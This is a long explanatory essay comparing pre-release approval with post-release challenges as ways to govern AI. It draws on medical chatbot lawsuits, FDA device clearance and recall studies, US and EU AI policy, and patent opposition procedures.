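# Approval before release and challenge after release as ways to control AI systems

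## Checking AI before release or acting afterwards: the basic terms

Governments can protect the public from harmful products in two ways. They can examine a product before anyone may use it, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with new medicines, or they can let it onto the market and rely on officials, courts and ordinary people to correct what goes wrong. Lawyers call the first approach *ex ante* (before the event) and the second *ex post* (after it). Most countries use a mix of both for drugs, cars and aircraft.

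For digital technology, control after release has long been the rule. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) recounts that since the 1990s legislators have held online services liable only for actual breaches of the law, not for failing to foresee harm. The European Union's AI Act departs from this approach: makers of AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk will have to put them through an assessment before sale. They will also have to monitor the systems in use and report serious incidents. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 at the earliest. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) treats the monitoring and reporting duties as part of a wider turn towards supervision after deployment. In the United States, a company can offer the public a general-purpose chatbot without asking any authority for permission.

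### Where each device could stop a medical chatbot

On 27 October 2026, the family of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, sued OpenAI over her death. Wan had epilepsy, and the lawsuit alleges that she died of a seizure after ChatGPT coached her on lowering the dose of her epilepsy drug (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*). Earlier, she had asked whether she could cut down her antidepressant pills without telling her doctor, and ChatGPT reportedly answered "yes, you can absolutely do that." Scott Winters, a Florida man, had sued OpenAI in July, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). OpenAI says the chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals.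 These allegations describe a plausible failure, which five legal devices could in principle catch at different moments.

Approval would come earliest. Under approval regulation, as described in *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating the most capable AI models, a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator consents based on safety experiments. An examiner could ask how the chatbot responds to an epileptic patient who wants to take fewer pills, and refuse permission if the answers were bad. Whether the FDA has such power over ChatGPT depends on "intended use". American law counts a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it announced that the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. *Health AI Chatbots are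 Legally Medical Devices* (2026), a Petrie-Flom Center article by two students, argues that this disclaimer does not settle the matter, because the FDA may also infer intent from a product's design and from what the maker knows about its customers' habits. The FDA has so far left such chatbots alone. Chris Robertson, a law professor at Boston University, told Law360 that the agency was giving companies "carte blanche".

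If an authority had approved the chatbot, outsiders might then file an opposition. This is a time-limited procedure, best known from European patents, in which they ask the granting authority to cancel or narrow what it granted. Neurologists with alarming transcripts could ask the authority to remove dosage advice from the chatbot's permitted uses. No authority has approved ChatGPT, so outsiders cannot file an opposition against it today.

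An insider might bring a qui tam suit, in which a private person (the relator) sues on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. In the United States, such a suit normally requires a false claim on public funds. If a developer hid failed safety tests while selling its chatbot to a veterans' hospital, an engineer who knew could sue. The engineer could not bring such a suit for Wan, who was using the chatbot privately.

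Almost anyone can file a citizen petition, which is a formal request that an agency investigate, make a rule or order a correction. A petitioner could, for example, ask the FDA to start treating health chatbots as devices. Filing a petition is easier than getting it granted. In a letter dated 11 August 2026, the FDA (2026) gave a docket number to a petition from the consumer group Public Citizen that bore the same date, and added that acceptance "in no way reflects the Agency's decision on the substantive merits".

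The last term, recall, means correcting or removing a product already in use, either because an authority orders it or because the maker has a legal duty to do so. For a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, a recall could be an update that stops it from giving dosage advice, or a shutdown of the service. The FDA can recall the medical devices it regulates, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts this power among the strengths of the American system for medical AI. However, the FDA does not use it on products it declines to treat as devices.

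The Wan family's suit is an ordinary liability claim rather than any of these. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) cites the many pending suits over chatbots, psychosis and suicide as evidence that such claims take years.

| Device | Who starts it | Who decides | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The developer, by applying | A regulator | Release, release on conditions, or no release |
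| Opposition | An outsider, within a fixed time | The authority that gave the approval | Cancellation or narrowing of the approval |
| Qui tam suit | A private person, often an insider | A court | Repayment and penalties, part of which goes to the relator |
| Citizen petition | Almost anyone | The agency that receives it | Whatever the agency could already do on its own, or nothing |
| Recall | The maker or an authority | The maker or the authority, with courts in reserve | Repair, restriction or removal |

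### Review, approval and challenge

A pre-release review is any outside check of a system before its release, whether or not the checker can stop the release. Approval is the binding kind of review, in which the developer must wait for consent. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* notes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute evaluate AI models but have no authority to set conditions on a system's deployment or to order a recall. If one of them found a dangerous flaw and the developer released the model anyway, the developer would not have defied any order. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that researchers who tried several language models on medical questions concluded that none was ready for direct patient care. Because the researchers are academics, their conclusion is advice, whereas the same conclusion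 from a body with the power of approval would keep a product off the market.

A challenge is a formal step, taken after release or approval, to have a system corrected, restricted, withdrawn or penalised. Angry posts and newspaper investigations are not challenges, though they often lead to one.

A person needs standing to bring a challenge, meaning the legal right to bring that challenge before that court or agency. Wan's parents can sue because they lost a daughter. A neurologist who only read about the case generally cannot sue over her death, but could petition the FDA.

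The burden of proof is the rule on which side must prove a point and how convincingly. It matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is with AI. Under an approval regime, the developer must show that the system is safe enough, so unclear evidence keeps it off the market. In most challenges after release, the complainant must show that something is wrong, and the system stays in use if the evidence is unclear. Two countries that accept the same level of risk could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same chatbot.

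### When a control acts, and who starts it

When control happens and who exercises it are separate questions. Officials can act after release, without waiting for a complaint. A Pennsylvania state investigator opened an account at Character.ai, a site where users create chatbot characters, searched for "psychiatry" and found "Emilie", a bot that claimed to be a medical professional. The state and its medical licensing board sued, as Law360 reported. Outsiders can also take part before approval, since the European Patent Office accepts objections from them while an application is pending, and the FDA lets members of the public speak at advisory meetings on drugs it has not yet approved.

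Controls before and after release also affect each other. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to test more before release. But a strict check before release may leave injured people with fewer ways to act afterwards. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) mentions that, under earlier FDA rules, approval in the highest-risk class of medical devices could shield a maker from some liability claims.

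### Police patrols and fire alarms

The best-known names for control by officials and control by outsiders come from political science. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes "police patrol" oversight, in which members of the US Congress go looking for misconduct in federal agencies, from "fire-alarm" oversight, in which they wait until an affected group complains. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress does supervise agencies, but mostly by the fire-alarm method, which critics who accused it of neglect had missed.

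In *Abdication or Delegation?*, McCubbins later explained why politicians prefer alarms. Waiting for complaints takes little of their time. A complaint also shows that constituents care about the problem, so politicians earn credit for fixing it, whereas a patrol may find problems that nobody minds. He adds that alarms are likely to secure better compliance because they bring targeted sanctions and rewards.

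This argument was about Congress overseeing agencies, and only part of it applies to agencies overseeing AI companies. Civil servants do not stand for election, so the point about credit is weaker for them, but the point about effort is, if anything, stronger. By 2025 Wan alone was averaging more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT, in Chinese, by Harrison Dupré's account. No inspectorate could read more than a small fraction of such messages across all users, while each user sees their own conversations without the state spending anything. Most challenges therefore work as fire alarms. Oppositions, qui tam suits and petitions all begin with an outsider who has noticed something and is willing to make the effort to pursue it. Recalls are mixed because they may start from an authority's own tests, the maker's data or accumulated complaints.

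However, outsiders can raise an alarm only if they know what is happening. In McCubbins' account, the American rules on agency procedure give them that information. An agency must announce that it is considering a new policy, take comments, and link its decision to the evidence, so interested groups learn of a plan in time to object. AI developers are not required to give the public comparable notice of how they test and change their models. Some harms also go unnoticed. If a chatbot gives bad advice, the record sits in a private log, which relatives may never think to read after a sudden death.

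The design of a procedure also determines who can afford to use it. McCubbins observes that elaborate procedures with strict tests of evidence favour groups with ample resources. His example is the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which originally had to contract out the writing of its safety rules to "offerors". Doing the work properly cost more than the commission could pay, so only groups willing to bear the expense took part. Similarly, an AI regulator that accepted petitions only with a full technical evaluation attached would probably receive them from rival companies and well-funded campaigns, but get few from patients.

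### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever decides whether an AI system may be used can err by allowing a harmful system or blocking a harmless one. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction*, from a website critical of the agency, makes the same distinction for medicines, calling it a type 1 error to allow a harmful drug and a type 2 error to disallow a beneficial one.

*Certified Safe* retells the classic case of a harmful product being let through. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of a common strep drug. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic compound found in antifreeze, and more than 100 people had died by the time FDA staff retrieved the remaining 234 gallons. In response, Congress passed a law in 1938 that required firms to submit evidence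 of safety before selling a new drug.

Medical chatbots give reason to worry about both mistakes. Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that chatbots in one study treated 52% of emergency cases as less serious than they were, but that language models have matched or beaten physicians on diagnostic reasoning in some other studies. In another test, researchers judged 19.6% of answers to health questions "highly problematic", according to HealthDay's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Can Give Misleading Health Advice* (2026). Developers replace their models every few months, so these rates apply only to the models tested. The rates also don't show how the same patients would have fared without access to a chatbot or a doctor, which one would need to know to estimate the harm a ban would do.

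The people harmed by the two mistakes are not equally visible. A patient killed by an approved drug can be identified, while one who dies because a useful drug was two years late usually never learns that it existed. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that, for this kind of reason, the FDA gives too much weight to harm it permits and too little to benefit it prevents, partly to avoid blame. This argument may not carry over to AI, because the bias they describe affects officials who must approve a product, and no official has to approve a general chatbot.

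That may change for some products. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It suggested a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on physician training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in the clinic, and monitoring once a device is on the market. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warned that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Public Citizen, mostly worried about bad devices being approved, has asked for randomised trials of AI devices in mental health care and for the highest-risk class to be the default.

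The timing of a control also determines who bears the burden of waiting for a decision. Under the 1938 law the FDA had 60 days to turn down an unsafe drug, and from 1962 it had 180, according to *Certified Safe*. The firm earns nothing from the product during that time, so the burden of approval falls first on the developer and then on any patients the product would have helped. With a challenge, the product normally stays in use while the agency or court deliberates, so the burden falls on the people exposed to it, who may not know that they are exposed. "Emilie" had already had roughly 45,000 interactions when the Pennsylvania investigator found its page. Regulators do learn things from actual use that no test before release would have shown them, but by then undoing the release is costly. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren,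 2024) models this trade-off.

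## How review before release works

AI-enabled medical devices are the best-documented case of AI approval before release. The FDA has cleared more than 1,300 of them, 78% for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Clearance is a lighter form of permission than full approval, but it is just as binding.

### From application to update

A company seeking FDA review of software that spots bleeding on brain scans begins by writing a statement of intended use. For example, the software might be intended to flag suspicious scans of adults so that a radiologist looks at them sooner. The FDA judges the software for that use only. The company then assembles a file that describes the software, the data behind it, its cybersecurity and the instructions for hospitals.

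The company also runs the tests. It typically runs the software on old scans that radiologists have already labelled, then reports how many bleeds the software caught and how many healthy scans it flagged. FDA staff read the results but do not normally repeat the tests. They can ask for more data, which pauses the agency's 90-day target for a decision. A prospective trial, in which doctors use the device on new patients, would be stronger evidence, but the usual route to market does not require one.

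That route is called 510(k), after a section of the law. Its standard is "substantial equivalence", meaning that the new device must be about as safe and effective as one already on the market, called the predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that gaps in the evidence can therefore pass from one product to the next. A product without a predicate can take the De Novo route, where the company has to show safety and effectiveness without relying on such a comparison. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval, usually with clinical trials.

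The FDA may clear the device or find that it isn't equivalent to an existing one, in which case the company faces a harder route to market. The agency often attaches conditions when it allows a device to be sold. It may restrict the device to prescription use or to certain patients, or require a warning on the label. For a novel device, it sets "special controls", such as a particular kind of performance test, which later products of the same type must also meet. Makers of the riskiest devices may have to run further studies after approval.

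This procedure fits AI worst when the software is updated. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission, which suits a scanner better than a model that its developer retrains every few months. Since the end of 2022, US law has let a company include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application. The plan lists the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one, and what result would rule the change out. Retraining the software on images from a new brand of scanner could fall within such a plan, but training it to detect tumours probably would not. The developer of a general-purpose model would struggle to write a plan, because it often discovers what a new model can do only after training it.

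### From voluntary to binding

American developers of general-purpose models face no comparable procedure. The checks that exist or that politicians have proposed differ mainly in the legal consequences of ignoring them.

| Arrangement | Who checks the system | Legal force | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of June 2026 | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | None | Voluntary framework |
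| White House accord | An auditor that the developer hires | None | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
| House audit proposals | Licensed independent auditors | Fines | Bill on audits introduced |
| EU conformity assessment | The developer or, for some systems, an outside body | No sale without it | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Senate draft | Still in dispute | Government could block a release | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |
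| FDA device review | The FDA, mostly on the maker's evidence | No sale without it | In force for medical devices |

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. On 5 May, the administration had announced voluntary agreements under which several developers would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to models before release, according to the consultancy EY. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of how well they can hack. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. An earlier version of the order had allowed 90 days, according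 to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

Section 3(c) states that nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can therefore decline to take part, or release a model despite the reviewers' concerns. The tests also cover only one kind of danger. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The tests reflect that concern, so they would not detect a chatbot that gives people with epilepsy bad advice about their medication.

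Outsiders have little power to check or challenge these reviews. The order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a citizen could not use it to sue over a careless review. By September the White House had a framework for the reviews but had not published it, so outsiders could not tell whether a review followed it. In a coalition letter of 9 September, posted by the advocacy group ARI (2026), several signatories urged the president to publish the framework.

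On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business xAI signed the White House accord, a one-page document providing for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord contained no dates, but the White House announced deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day.

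A White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says these controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that there is no date for the auditors to finish their work. None of the announced commitments requires a company to hold back a model until its auditor has reported. The accord may well improve what companies know about their own models, but it gives nobody outside them a say over a release.

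Members of the House of Representatives want to require audits by law. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* describes a draft that would require large developers to hire licensed auditors to check every six months whether they are following their safety plans. The auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to publish the risks it had assessed and the results, and each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft targets catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or an AI acting without real human oversight. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that Representatives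 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have since introduced a bill on audits and transparency reports.

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system can be sold, but for most of these systems the developer does the assessment itself, with no outside review. The Act lists what a high-risk system needs, including risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation, human oversight and adequate accuracy. For example, the developer of a program that ranks job applicants checks its own product against the list, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity.

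Outside review applies mainly to some biometric systems and to products whose own safety laws already require independent testing. The reviewers, called "notified bodies", examine the documentation, can ask for access to the test data, and issue a certificate that expires after four or five years unless they renew it. A substantial change to a system requires a new assessment, but changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial, much as with the FDA's change plans.

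The duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI moved both dates (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). General-purpose models themselves do not go through conformity assessment, though the EU has some powers over them once they are on the market.

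Among the American proposals, a Senate draft would come closest to requiring approval before release. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most capable models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could contest the decision in federal court. The reported terms don't give outsiders a matching right to contest a decision not to block a model. The bill would also override state AI laws. Drawing on Reuters, Stan (2026) wrote in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on 14 September that the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should hold. Another 2026 Senate proposal is for 45-day access to models, compared with the order's maximum of 30 days. Federal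 review was still voluntary when the White House announced the accord's deadlines in December.

A power to block releases is weaker than an approval requirement in one respect, because the developer can release the model if officials do nothing. An understaffed agency would therefore let most models through by default.

### Should developers have to prove a system lawful first?

In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale go further than the Senate draft, proposing that the law presume a high-risk AI system unlawful until its developer shows otherwise. The developer would first assess the risks itself. If the risks were high, it would have to apply to an authority, such as a data protection agency, and prove that the system is accurate, fair and free of unlawful discrimination.

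Malgieri and Pasquale want developers to justify an AI system before its first use, largely because developers can find problems that the people it judges cannot. Suppose a hiring program marks down applicants over 50. A rejected applicant receives a short email and cannot know that age played a part, let alone prove it. The developer could find out in an afternoon by comparing the scores of older and younger applicants with similar records. A right to an explanation afterward does little for people who never learn that a program judged them.

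The argument is strong for a program like this one, since a fairly simple test exists and the developer holds the data. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which may be harmless when one customer uses it but discriminatory when another does. The developer would have to prove something about uses it has not seen.

Critics of licensing reply that regulators have no agreed tests to apply, and recent events support them. The European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties largely because the technical standards defining them were late. In the Senate talks, the main dispute is over who should run the safety tests. An authority without a good test would have to take the developer's word or refuse permission without a clear reason. The history of medicines suggests that this problem need not be permanent. In 1962 Congress required proof that new drugs work, but the FDA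 did not specify in detail what counts as an adequate study until 1970. However, the FDA could build on the controlled trial, which scientists already used, and nobody has an equally settled way of showing that a general-purpose model is safe.

A further objection is that a licence covers only the version the authority examined. Developers change their models after release, and customers connect them to new tools and data. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. Change plans and expiring certificates help with a developer's own updates, but they do little about changes by customers and nothing about altered copies.

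Licensing may also favour large firms, even apart from the cost of delay. Preparing an application costs much the same whether a product has a thousand users or a hundred million, so a large company pays less per user. How much this matters depends on who needs a licence. The Senate draft would cover only the most capable models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies that have them. All three could afford to apply. Malgieri and Pasquale's scheme would also cover hiring and credit software, where many developers are small, so the objection is stronger against their proposal.

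### What device reviews have missed

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024 to measure how often cleared devices later turned out to have problems. Sixty devices (6.3%) had at least one recall, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 recalls, and delays or loss of function for 44. At the end of the study 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

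About 43% of the recalls began within 12 months of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. Each recall is counted separately, so a device with many recalls has a large effect on this figure. But an estimated 96.6% of devices went through their first year without any recall.

Lee and colleagues also looked at whether the FDA's public summary of each device reported any clinical validation, meaning a test on patient data. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of manufacturer, the medical specialty and the period of clearance. Among recalled devices, those without validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those tested on existing records and 2.0 for those tested in a prospective trial. Prospective trials are the more demanding test, but the recalled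 devices that had one did not average fewer recalls than those tested on existing records.

The study cannot show that missing validation caused the recalls, because companies that skip clinical tests may also be careless in other ways. Recalls also depend on somebody noticing a fault. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that this may reflect investor pressure to launch quickly, but these companies' devices may also be in more hospitals, where more people can find faults. The figures are also relevant to the worry about large firms. Nearly half of the devices came from companies that are not publicly traded, so clearance has evidently not kept such companies out of the market, though requiring a trial for every device might make it harder for them to enter.

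A later study found a less certain link between clinical performance studies and recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Of these, 43 were recalled, at a median of 458 days after authorisation. In the raw data, 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study were recalled, against 2.6% of those with one. Ren and colleagues then adjusted for other device features and for problems reported by users and regulators. For a typical device with no such reports, they estimated the risk of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost entirely.

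The adjustment may hide part of the effect. If poor testing leads to more faults, and faults lead to recalls, then holding the reported faults constant leaves some of the harm from poor testing out of the estimate. Reporting a study also doesn't guarantee that the study was good. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, 13 of 43 recalled devices had a clinical study, and only four of those 13 studies came with details of their design. On this evidence, asking for clinical tests before release would probably prevent some recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest either requiring prospective tests or granting clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data.

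None of these studies shows whether review is worth having. They count the faulty devices that passed review, but not those that the FDA rejected or that companies never submitted because they expected a refusal. Judging whether review is worthwhile would require a comparable group of devices sold without it. The studies also do not provide evidence against stricter forms of approval, since nearly all the devices were cleared through 510(k), which is a light check.

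The results are even harder to apply to general-purpose models, because many of the recalled products were machines with AI inside. In Ren and colleagues' data, 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware had a recall, compared with 2.1% of standalone software, which is closer to a chatbot. The lower figure probably understates how often software has faults, because developers can often fix them with a routine update, and Lee and colleagues left out updates that were not labelled as recalls.

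The largest difference between a cleared device and a general-purpose chatbot is that the device has a stated use. If the FDA clears software for finding bleeds on adult brain scans, a hospital learns something about how it performs that task, but nothing about how it performs on children or tumours. The agency could in principle examine a chatbot's advice on epilepsy drugs in the same way, but a patient would learn nothing from that clearance about the chatbot's answers on blood clots. Use is hard to control even with narrow devices. In Ren and colleagues' study, reports linked 12 of the 43 recalled devices to people using the product in ways the maker had not expected, more than to any other problem. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot leaves the choice of use to the user.

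## Opposition: contesting an approval after it is granted

Examiners sometimes let faulty products through, as the recalls of cleared medical devices show. Patent offices expect to make mistakes too, and many let outsiders contest a patent soon after granting it. A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention, usually for up to 20 years, and doesn't certify that the invention is safe. But an office grants a patent only after checking, among other things, that the invention is new and not obvious, so decades of oppositions show how well outsiders can correct an official examination.

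### Why examiners need outsiders

US patent examiners spend an average of 20 hours on an application, according to a government audit cited in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), in which Google asked the Supreme Court to protect one of the US procedures for challenging patents. In that time they must search for "prior art", anything already public that shows the invention to be old or obvious. The decisive document may be in an obscure journal or a language the examiner cannot read. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, points out that examiners deal mainly with the applicant, while competitors often know the field well and have a business interest in removing bad patents.

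Levin and Levin's *Benefits and Costs of an Opposition Process* describes a US patent on setting higher markups for products whose buyers are less sensitive to price. The idea was already in economics textbooks, which examiners trained in science and engineering did not normally consult. An AI regulator staffed by computer scientists could be just as unaware of what neurologists know about epilepsy drugs.

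Levin and Levin also modelled how a cheaper way to challenge patents would affect competitors. Firm A holds a patent that may be invalid, and firm B has a competing product that would infringe it. If B launches, A will sue. B therefore launches only if (1 − p)π ≥ L, where p is B's estimate of the chance that the patent survives in court, π is B's profit if it wins, and L is its legal costs. Suppose B would make $3 million if it won and gives the patent a 60% chance of surviving, so its expected gain is $1.2 million. In 2001 the median American suit of that size cost $1.5 million, so B would have stayed out of the market despite a 40% chance that the patent was invalid. European officials put the cost of an opposition at under $100,000 for each side, which would have made a challenge worthwhile. B could also have filed an opposition without waiting for A to sue.

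If challenging a patent is cheap, some firms will fight over patents that they would otherwise have licensed or left alone. Levin and Levin concluded that the cost of these extra disputes was probably small compared with the benefits, but they assumed that a successful challenger gains access to a market. A patient group that opposed an AI approval would gain no such access, so even a modest fee might deter it.

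### A European opposition, step by step

Anyone except the owner can oppose a European patent within nine months of its grant. Opponents need not show that the patent affects them, and they can act through an intermediary to keep their identity secret. They pay the European Patent Office (EPO) a fee of less than €1,000 and submit their arguments and evidence in writing.

The law allows an opponent to make three kinds of argument: that the invention does not qualify for a patent, usually because it is not new or is obvious; that the patent explains the invention too poorly for a skilled person to reproduce it; or that the patent covers more than the original application did. An objection that the patent will raise prices would fail because it is none of these.

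The owner normally has four months to reply and may offer to narrow the patent. Three experienced examiners then take over the case. According to the EPO's quality report for 2025, their chair is never the person who chaired the original examination, and where possible all three are new to the patent. They send both sides a preliminary opinion and usually hold a hearing, then revoke the patent, narrow it or uphold it unchanged. If the opponent drops out, perhaps after a private deal with the owner, the office can continue the case without them.

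In 2023 the European Patent Office (EPO) revoked 38% of opposed patents, narrowed about 32% and upheld 30%, according to Wilson Gunn's *Patent Oppositions at the European Patent Office*. The EPO describes these shares as consistent over the years. The 70% revoked or narrowed can't be generalized to all European patents, because opponents pick patents that look weak or stand in their way. In 2025 they opposed only 2.1% of granted patents, and nobody knows how many of the rest would have survived opposition.

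A standard case took 19.1 months on average in 2025, excluding cases with more than one opponent, which are probably slower. The losing side then appeals in around 42% of cases. Bardehle Pagenberg's *UPC Fact Check* (2025) reports that in the appeals the office's boards decided on their substance in 2024, 60% of the patents were revoked, 35% were narrowed and 5% were upheld as originally granted. The 5% figure understates how many patents survive because, as the patent attorney firm Mewburn Ellis notes, the office counts a case separately as a dismissed appeal when an opponent appeals and loses.

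The patent stays in force throughout the opposition, and an appeal suspends a revocation. An owner can therefore keep using a bad patent for years after an opponent has shown its flaws. According to WIPO, many countries accept this because allowing objections only before the grant would make every applicant wait for the objection period to pass, although few applications attract any objection. Opposition after the grant creates uncertainty only for the patents that somebody challenges.

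### The two American procedures

The United States has had two comparable procedures since Congress passed the America Invents Act in 2011. In both, administrative judges at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) rule on each "claim", a numbered statement of what the patent covers.

| | European opposition | US post-grant review | US inter partes review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing window | Nine months from grant | Nine months from grant | From nine months onwards, but within a year if the patent owner has sued the challenger |
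| Grounds | Not patentable, poorly explained, or broader than the application | Almost any ground of invalidity | Not new or obvious, based on patents and printed publications |
| Threshold for opening a case | A properly reasoned opposition | Usually, at least one claim is more likely than not invalid | Reasonable likelihood of winning on at least one claim |
| May the office turn away a case that meets the threshold? | No | Yes | Yes |
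| Time to decision | 19.1 months on average in standard cases | One year from opening, or 18 months for good cause | One year from opening, or 18 months for good cause |

The office first takes about six months to decide whether to open a case, so even a prompt American review lasts around a year and a half. Companies use inter partes review far more often than post-grant review. One reason, according to Google's petition, is that owners never enforce most patents, so other companies have little cause to challenge one, or even to know about it, until the owner threatens them.

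An inter partes review costs the challenger more than $50,000 in official fees and usually several hundred thousand dollars for lawyers and experts. That is far more than the fee for a European opposition but much less than the cost of a trial. Google cites a 2017 survey that put the median cost of litigating a high-value patent at $3 million. The saving is often smaller, because more than 80% of inter partes reviews run alongside a court case in which the challenger also disputes the patent's validity. *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026), a presentation by C4IP, an advocacy group that wants stronger patents, attributes the 80% figure to the USPTO.

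In the years before 2025, the judges cancelled every claim under review in roughly two-thirds of their final decisions. Like the European figures, this rate covers only selected patents, because the office had already turned away the weakest petitions and many of the other disputes had settled.

### How the US office closed its own door

The director of the USPTO may open an inter partes review only if the challenger has a reasonable likelihood of winning, and may decline even then. Until 2025, the office opened a review in about 65% of cases, according to Google.

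In March 2025 the patent office started to consider other reasons for refusing a petition before looking at its merits. By June it was turning away about 60% of petitions at this stage, according to *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB* (Squires and Duffy, 2026), a memo from the office's director and general counsel to its judges. One reason was the patent's age. The office held that the owner of a patent in force for six years or more had "settled expectations" of keeping it, and a challenger had to show why a review should go ahead anyway.

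In January 2025, before the office announced the new practice, Google petitioned against a 2010 patent that the company VirtaMove was asserting against it in court. The office refused the petition in July, reasoning that the patent had been in force for more than 14 years.

John Squires, who became director in September 2025, went further and took the decision on whether to open reviews away from the judges on 20 October, as Carrano, Edwards and colleagues (2026) describe in *PTAB Announces New Institution Policy, and Proposes Rule Barring Parallel Challenges*. According to a count cited in Google's petition, the office handled 105 petitions in the following weeks. It refused 99 for discretionary reasons and two on the merits, and opened four reviews. Law360's *PTAB Filings Crashed After Squires And Stewart's Shake-Ups* reports that new filings fell sharply at the end of the year. Estimates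 of the change in the share of petitions that led to a review differ with the period and the method. Google cites a fall from about 65% to 37%, while Fish & Richardson's *Post-Grant Report* gives 68% for the 2024 fiscal year and 42% for part of fiscal 2026.

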